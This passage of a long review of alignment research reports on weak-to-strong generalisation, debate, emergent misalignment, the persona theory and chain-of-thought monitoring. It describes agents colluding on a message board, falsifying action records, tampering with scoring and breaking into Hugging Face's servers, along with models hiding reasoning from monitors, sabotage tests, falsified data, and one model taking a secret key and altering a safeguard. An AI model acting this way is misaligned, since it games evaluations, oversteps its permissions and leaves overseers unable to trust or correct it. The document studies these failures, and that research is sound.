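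They also tried a chain of models, each teaching a slightly stronger one, which resembles Carlsmith's plan for each generation of AI to help align the next. The chain helped with chess, but in early trials it helped only a little with the language tasks and not at all with human preferences.

When the students were much more capable than their teacher, they often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem for superhuman models, which will probably know human behaviour so well that they can easily learn to say what a human would say, whether or not it is true. The students had also read text by people who were good at these tasks, an advantage that a superhuman model may lack because nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

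Later research has improved the methods without removing these problems. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that existing methods are still far from recovering strong models' full abilities, and proposes ignoring weak labels that would probably do harm. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which the student's performance approaches its teacher's unless developers constrain the training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak teachers also vary more in quality on unfamiliar data. Its method has the student learn which of several teachers to rely on, and the student usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which it was.

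All these experiments measure whether a model gives the right answer. A model could learn to label every rogue action correctly and still take rogue actions itself, so even a full recovery would show only that it knew what its teachers meant.

### Weak judges and debate

Researchers can also try to improve the teacher's judgement through debate, in which two AIs point out each other's errors. The theorems about debate describe ideal play, so experiments are needed to show how well real judges do. These experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A human who relied on one superintelligent adviser might have a more severe version of this problem.

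In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, where random guessing would score 50%, but did not improve after consultancy. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

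Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related point that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. When groups of similar judges discussed a question, those who started in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those who started in a mistaken minority switched to the correct one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

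Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one AI solve a programming or logic problem and another criticise the solution before a judge assessed it. The criticism raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if the critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work out what the program does with it. In the two pairings where criticism didn't help, the judges tended to summarise it without checking it.

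Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But a superintelligent critic would easily meet the first condition and might make the second impossible to meet, because a judge who cannot follow an objection can only take it on trust.

A cooperative format may suit very weak judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two AIs settle their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. With one pair of AIs, this format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. It also gives up much of the protection that competition provides.

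#### Training against a weaker judge

These experiments tested debate as an aid to judgement but did not use the verdicts to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a judge's verdicts to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems. They rewarded the model whenever the judge, a weaker model called Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could tell when the judge was wrong.

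Without debate, the model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in its scoring. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a critic as well, whose reward grew as the solver's shrank. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for answers that were actually correct. Debate therefore recovered

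(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the weak judge had cost. The more important difference is that accuracy held up as training continued. On real tasks without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop.

A still weaker judge fell for bad answers sooner, though another round of debate made up for this. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also stopped it from explaining complicated errors properly. They think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

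A weaker overseer can sometimes keep a stronger model honest about mathematics. Restraint is harder to supervise this way, because there is no simple way to check an objection such as "this plan manipulates the voters."

### A small lesson with broad effects

Training can also teach a model far more than its developers intend. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

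It also gave hostile answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When asked about AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

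In one comparison, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The model did not become hostile in the same way. They infer that the hostility depended on the intention the code seemed to express.

People would draw a similar distinction. A programmer who secretly puts security flaws in strangers' software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while a lecturer who writes flawed code for a class is just doing her job. Some evidence suggests that the model's internal activity follows this pattern. Other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that grows stronger with such training, and weakening it suppresses the misaligned behaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training seems to have moved the model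 towards a kind of character it had already learned from human writing.

But the effect surprised the researchers, and some of its details are not very human. The model gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them in a format that resembled its training, such as Python code. A malicious person would probably not become more malicious because of the format of his answers. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on sequences full of numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, and its answers were most hostile when the questions imitated the layout of the training examples. A safety test in a format unlike the training data could miss most of the problem.

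Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs that such effects may become easier to forecast. A model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards, though someone still has to think of the right questions.

The two readings are compatible. Human character explains fairly well why the model became hostile and why a change of context prevented it, but this explanation came after the discovery. Developers can't use it to predict which details of their training a model will treat as signs of character. They might reward a model for declining power in a clumsy simulation, hoping to teach restraint, and instead teach it to say the right thing when someone is obviously testing it.

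Broad generalisation can also help. In a follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe, the misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a small amount of further training on good examples, even from a different field, greatly reduced it.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, turn the reading based on human character into a general theory of AI assistants. Predicting human writing requires a model to portray characters. To continue a story in which Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model needs some grasp of what both of them want. Post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues think its traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

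According to the theory, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising him for playing a bully in the school play. The theory explains emergent misalignment and the effect of changing an example's context, which developers can do deliberately to make a bad example harmless.

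The theory also accounts for some stranger results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it said that the United States had 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. Another group trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had been trained on no examples of Pangolin's answers.

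#### Evidence from behaviour and internal activity

AI assistants often behave as if they were drawing on human characters. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal. The model had probably read about it, since Bostrom's paperclip-maker, originally an example of a mind quite unlike ours, has become a stock character in human writing.

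Studies of models' internal activity suggest the same thing. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work after post-training, which suggests that most of the model's features keep their meaning. One group found a direction in models' activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. It exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional humans. When other researchers strengthened features that respond to human secrecy or flattery in ordinary text, the Assistant became secretive or flattering.

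Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may notice them more often. Pierucci and colleagues criticise the same bias towards the familiar.

Some behaviour is much less human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish make them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limits or faults in the underlying model that make it portray the Assistant badly. Similarly, a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too.

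This may be right in each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the persona and alien behaviour as a poor performance of it. The distinction between the character and the model that portrays it also matters less for safety than for psychology. If a string of gibberish can switch off a restraint, the restraint has failed, wherever the fault lies.

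If the theory holds, the motives of a dangerous AI should look familiar, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers could then use human examples as a guide when looking for these motives, which would weaken premise 2 of the doubt. They would still have to deal with the motives, since ambitious and resentful humans have done plenty of harm.

### Whether anything lies behind the persona

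A well-behaved Assistant is less reassuring if something else in the model has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on this, of which these are the main ones:

| View | What has aims | What could go wrong despite a good Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | The underlying model, which plays the Assistant for alien reasons | The model drops the character and pursues its own goals |
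| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | The actor distorts the role to suit himself |
| Router | To a limited extent, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play | The choice of characters serves an end that none of them has |
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the model runs as a computer runs programs | The model portrays the Assistant badly |

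Suppose that a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could make Alice lie, or its router, which selects the character, could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, so the system would deceive people without any character being dishonest. A detector that looked for a character's intention to deceive would miss this.

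Existing evidence does not settle which of these views is right. Without the usual chat format, trained assistants mostly continue text as pretrained models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote more of the file. An alien agent with steady goals might have used the opportunity to pursue them, so Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

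Another experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with a probability puzzle (heads) or for a program to work out how best to poison a city's water (tails). The message stops just before the result. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances.

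Defenders of the shoggoth view can explain this by supposing that the underlying model has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Those of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. A third explanation is that the model has learned to predict that stories will go the way the Assistant would like.

#### What would tell the views apart

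Researchers could repeat the coin test with outcomes that the Assistant dislikes or does not care about. If the model consistently favoured some of these, the Assistant's leaking preferences could not be the reason. Researchers could also have the model play many different characters and check whether events keep drifting towards the same outcome, whatever the characters want. An alien agent behind the characters might cause such a drift, but a model that works like an operating system should not.

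If the model has a router, its internal activity should show a switch between characters just before the answers that training rewards. Researchers could detect this switch by tracking the features for Alice and Bob, even though both characters are honest. If the operating-system view is right, disabling the parts of the model that portray characters should also stop it from pursuing goals. Any planning that continued would be evidence that the model has goals outside those characters.

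In one study, less than 1% of features first appeared in post-training. Such features often concern things like refusing requests, and Marks and colleagues do not know whether they extend the Assistant or amount to something new. A hidden agent that wanted to avoid detection would try to pass any test of behaviour, so evidence from inside the model would carry more weight.

### Whether a persona would last

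*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, accepts for the sake of argument that the persona theory is roughly true and that Claude behaves well now. It argues that the persona would still not grow into a friendly superintelligence, because the training data contains no real example of one and the model would have to extrapolate from human characters.

The essay uses the example of a robot that is making coffee when a baby gets in its way to illustrate how a persona works today. A friendly character will not think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. But a superintelligence would have to choose between actions involving things humans have no concept of, and the record of human character doesn't show what a kind person would do about them.

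People who became far more intelligent would have to extend their values too. The essayist expects them to do this through human learning and reflection, whereas developers would make Claude more intelligent by rewarding it for correct answers to vast numbers of maths and programming problems. In reply to a comment, he compares the human process to a paintball and Claude's to an arrow, which two friends shoot at the same wall in the dark. The arrow will probably miss the paint, and he expects the miss to be fatal because he thinks human value is fragile.

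This argument is stronger against a sovereign AI than against one that only has to keep refusing to seize power, because the second AI might keep refusing even if its other values drifted a lot.

In the essay's comments, one reader points out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate either, so some ways of improving humans might be just as dangerous. Another doubts that an AI would reach some threshold and start guessing afresh how a superintelligence behaves. This commenter expects the motives that developers reinforced all along to mostly persist, and sees the danger in a persona that had only pretended to be virtuous and could stop once it had enough power. A third suggests that developers only need trustworthy AIs that can do research at about human level, which could then work on the harder problem. Human writing contains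 plenty of models for that character. This proposal is close to Carlsmith's plan.

Others hope a well-meaning AI would notice the danger of building an unsafe successor and advise against it. The essay answers that if Claude refused to work, Anthropic would retrain it.

#### What heavy reinforcement learning might do

Marks and colleagues share part of the essay's concern. Reinforcement learning can produce a goal-directed system with no human character, as AlphaZero's training did. They think language models rely on personas partly because post-training mostly consists of conversations, and a model that can already portray people has an easy way to do well in them. That reason might not apply if developers trained an AI to run hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Much more post-training would also give a model more opportunity to develop aims outside any persona.

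It is unclear how much models learn from scratch in post-training. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mainly brings out abilities models already have. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues say that developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but that the persona theory did not seem to them any less useful for predicting behaviour. This is an informal impression covering only one year, and they know their own company's models best.

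One commenter on the essay gives a reason to hope that reinforcement learning preserves a model's character. In a common form of it, the model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the best of them. Each attempt is something the existing persona might have written, so the result may be the same character, succeeding more often. This is plausible for a single round, but each later round starts from the model that the previous one changed. If each of 50 independent rounds favoured behaviour that the current persona would show once in 1,000 attempts, the result could be something that the original persona would have produced once in 10^150 attempts. The character could therefore change completely even if no round reinforced behaviour that was very unusual for it at the time.

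Another commenter thinks that short-term rewards have little effect on a model's long-term goals. He suspects that developers could train a model that is excellent at programming to pursue many different visions of the future without making it worse at programming. If so, heavy training on code need not damage a model's good character, but it would do nothing to protect it either.

### Building in social drives

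Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies what brain science implies for AI safety, would rather give an AI some of the drives that make humans care about one another. In 2001, Yudkowsky mentioned copying human friendship instincts as one option, but Byrnes tries to work out how such instincts operate. In his account, older parts of the brain supply innate rewards, and the rest of the brain learns from them throughout life. Some of these rewards are social, in that people tend to feel good when someone they care about is happy, or when they imagine that people they admire would approve of what they are doing. He calls the second kind "Approval Reward".

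Approval Reward could help explain human restraint. Someone who takes pride in being honest is rewarded partly by the honest act itself, and would lose that reward by telling a lie, even one that led to a better result. This mechanism differs from portraying an honest character. If an AI had similar drives, its values might develop somewhat as human values do as it learned, which would answer the complaint in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* that training and human growth are different processes. When a commenter raised Byrnes's idea, the essay's author said that he did not know exactly how human values form. The commenter thought that language models learn differently in any case, because they complete short tasks and are at best rewarded for how they did them.

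The proposal makes the mind less alien and so avoids much of the original question, but nobody yet knows how to write these drives as a reward that software can calculate. The software would have to recognise happiness or approval, and Hibbard's plan to train machines on smiling faces shows how easily that could go wrong. Human social drives also work among people of roughly equal power who need one another's help, but they have not reliably restrained people who gained absolute power. The wish to be well thought of leads people to flatter and conceal as well as to behave decently, so an AI with the same wish would have a reason to mislead its overseers.

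## What deployed systems show and what researchers expect

Companies use language models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own with tools, and these agents encounter situations nobody planned for. Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so people can't assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new cases as a person would.

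He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what it is told, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to its principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. Restraint depends mostly on value alignment. A clerk who pays every invoice as instructed shows goal alignment. If she stops because an invoice looks fraudulent, she shows value alignment.

Pachocki sees a weakness in each of the two main ways to train for it. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well on average but depends on the situations that training covers. He gives the attack by OpenAI's agents as an example of a gap in that coverage. Developers can also build on the good characters in human writing, as the persona selection model suggests. But if they then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, it may learn to twist its decent-sounding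 reasoning to permit whatever achieves the objective. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. After the attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

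On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had a task they could not honestly complete. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but one of them set up a place where others could read its messages. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually did.

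The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they didn't think this would be enough. A published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past something that wasn't there. They tried to swap the practice programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and tamper with the scoring. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

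On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers to look for clues about the scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours by then, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, and about 700 agents took part overall. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

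OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or past attempts for about 30. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how they were being scored rather than to steal answers.

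This aim is easy to understand. A student who suspects that an exam question has no answer might break into the school office to look at the marking scheme. The agents also dealt with one another in familiar ways. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent that had promised to take part in such an experiment hesitated, writing that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget but that "continuity and fairness" were reasons to go ahead. It seems to have decided to keep its promise. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which may partly explain this behavior.

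But a motive can be alien and still easy to describe, as the paperclip-maker's is. Hundreds of agents committed crimes for a score, and some gave up their own score for the sake of strangers' scores. A student wants a good mark to get a degree or a job, but an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so a pass could do nothing more for it. Years of training on scores might explain such a drive, though the investigation did not cover its origin. The incident is therefore a poor example of an incomprehensible mind. It is a fairly good example of a strange drive that people could understand, though understanding it afterwards did not protect Hugging Face.

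A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay on Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, proposes a simpler explanation. In the reader's view, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. On this reading, the attack was a small case of instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks all sought the same access and information.

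### A boundary the agents kept

In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many remarks by agents acknowledging that they were breaking the rules, and no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another carried on but took care not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

A third agent discovered that it could send email and considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), so it asked the other agents to consent or object. One objected, and the plan went no further. According to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the objector was the agent that had found the login details and worked out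 how to use them against Hugging Face.

Pachocki also says that the agents respected the boundary against social engineering but crossed others that they should have learned from training in different settings. He blames uneven coverage in training, which fits the facts well. An agent that generally respected other people's property would be unlikely to break into a company's servers but refuse to send a polite email. People's scruples are uneven too, and someone who would never shoplift may be willing to copy software. But people know roughly which scruples to expect of each other, whereas OpenAI did not know which ones its agents had.

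Even this boundary may have been narrower than it looks. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. His example of the most severe cases is an agent that proposed a malicious code change with a misleading description. Anyone who approved the change based on that description would have been manipulated. The agents might have learned a concept of social engineering that covers emails to strangers but not descriptions of code, much like Carlsmith's schmonesty, but one or two cases are too few to establish this.

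Large numbers of agents also make restraint harder to rely on. If each of the 533 agents had been 99% likely to refuse, independently of the others, about five would still have joined, and the chance that all of them refused would have been

0.99^533 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. One agent that shares what it finds may be enough to start an attack.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cases they note. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, and they did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Sol had itself taken a small part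 in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Its summary of the misleading code change did not make clear that the change was malicious.

The exact counts are therefore uncertain. The conclusion about the agents' aim is better supported, because how they spent their time matches what they wrote. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants researchers to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

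### Reading what models write

The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' chains of thought, so its reliability depends on how candid the agents were in them. There is some reason to trust it here. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of actions, apparently all small tests, but the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One explanation that Wijk and colleagues consider is that OpenAI tried to avoid training on chains of thought, which may have left the agents unconcerned about who read them.

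Researchers have long known that this openness might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which Pachocki co-wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called readable reasoning a unique opportunity for safety and warned that monitoring it would miss some misbehaviour. It argued that monitoring worked because models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems and were bad at keeping information out of it, even when told to.

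Pachocki now says that OpenAI can rely on such monitoring less and less, for three reasons:

- Agents mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning down.

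The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a test in which researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a trivia question at all, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

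Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside innocent text. The danger may therefore be largely confined to misdeeds simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. But tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

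OpenAI also used tests from *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) to measure how well a second model could work out what Astra had done. When this monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. In a few settings the gap remained because Astra gave a plausible reason for its answer but left out something else that had influenced it. Someone who read only the chain of thought would get a clear but partly false explanation. This would be a failure of honesty or self-knowledge, not a sign of concepts beyond human understanding.

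In other tests, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a project. Astra evaded monitors much more often than Sol did when they read only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. OpenAI's working system sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In some cases, though, Astra tried to evade a monitor simply because it knew of one.

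OpenAI is still investigating why Astra controls its reasoning so well. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chains of thought in training. It also claims that the decline in monitorability has little or nothing to do with recurrent depth, a new technique that lets a model repeat some of its internal computation before it writes. *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary, doubts this claim. If the commentary is right, the decline results partly from a design choice, which developers could in principle reverse.

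#### Strange language

A model's written reasoning can also drift away from ordinary English. In the 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research study of scheming that gave Carlsmith his "fairly creepy" impression, a model used words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "illusions" in ways hard for an outsider to follow. These words might be shorthand, noise left over from training, or terms with a private meaning.

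The agents in the July attack also had a private vocabulary, and people learned much of it within days. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by illegitimate means, because they thought the scorer would count this against it. Wijk and colleagues understood the word once they knew what the agents believed about the scorer. They at first mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, when it was part of an agent's name. This looks like the partial failure of translation that Davidson thought people could repair. Repairing it was possible because the agents were discussing familiar things, such as computers and exam results, but it took much longer than an overseer would have had to stop the attack.

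### Signs of better restraint

OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and its tests show large improvements. It ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the models in normal use:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a barrier after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
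| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Some of Astra's restraint seems to have generalised to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI built the test with warnings after it had finished training Astra. It built the test with a forbidden system after the Hugging Face incident and did not create training exercises to match it, though Astra's training did penalise cheating in other tasks.

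Another test shows how far that conclusion can be trusted. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. OpenAI's test presented a similar temptation, and Astra never gave in. In the institute's test, Astra considered what it was allowed to do in every transcript checked for such reasoning, and often went ahead anyway. It may have realised that the targets were simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's choices.

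OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff to see what Astra would do in ordinary work. Its monitor flagged 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 such actions. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it altered a safeguard to release a change the user wanted in a hurry.

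Both actions served the user's request, which fits Carlsmith's earlier observation that most known misbehaviour has had aims a person could recognise. OpenAI says such behaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish and from assuming that anything not forbidden is allowed. People make the same mistake, and clearer instructions can reduce it, as the institute's test also suggests.

However, the monitor judged each model by reading its chain of thought, and Astra's chains of thought tend to contain less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehavior. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did much better in tests that looked at its actions. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left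 out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Apollo Research found an even bigger difference in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained how false data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. If an AI fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^n, so a perfect record in *n* tests makes it unlikely that *p* is above about

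3/n,

which for 20,000 tests is about 1 in 6,700. This limit holds only for situations like the test. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo's testers therefore did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

The tests and incidents cannot rule out motives that people would fail to recognise. OpenAI's monitor has a category for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. It put none of Astra's actions there, but it can use that category only when it detects a plan. If an AI were pursuing something that no human concept matched, its actions might look like scattered careless mistakes, or like good work. Researchers who classify misbehaviour by its apparent motive will mostly find familiar motives. The record is therefore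 better evidence that familiar motives can cause serious harm than that unfamiliar ones are absent.

### What researchers expect

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Only about 20% thought it more likely than not that users of typical advanced AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its own decision-making in a way people could understand.

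The survey question was about explanations for ordinary users, who know less than a specialist with access to a model's internal activity. The survey also predates commercial models that reason at length in writing. Those models made the pessimists look wrong for a while, because anyone with access to the chain of thought could read something close to a model's reasons. Astra's results suggest that this improvement may not last until 2028.

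OpenAI expects that if coming generations bring a similar decline, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity, which research on the J-space might support, can make up some of the loss. He doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI. This makes his plan partly circular, because people would need to trust those AIs before they had the theory they need to judge whether to trust them. He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common.

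People outside OpenAI disagree about how much time is left. The investigator who wrote for Planned Obsolescence called the July attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. One reader who commented on the full report asked whether monitoring chains of thought would stop being a sensible solution within a year. Another thought that was too strong, because the reasoning was still reasonably legible and models did not seem close to serious scheming without it.

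A third worried less about strange language than about quantity. An employee responsible for alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents might see only summaries written by other AIs, and there might be no single transcript that showed the agents were working together. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they studied the July attack. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits analysing roughly a week of activity, and they still had to trust an AI's account of much of it.
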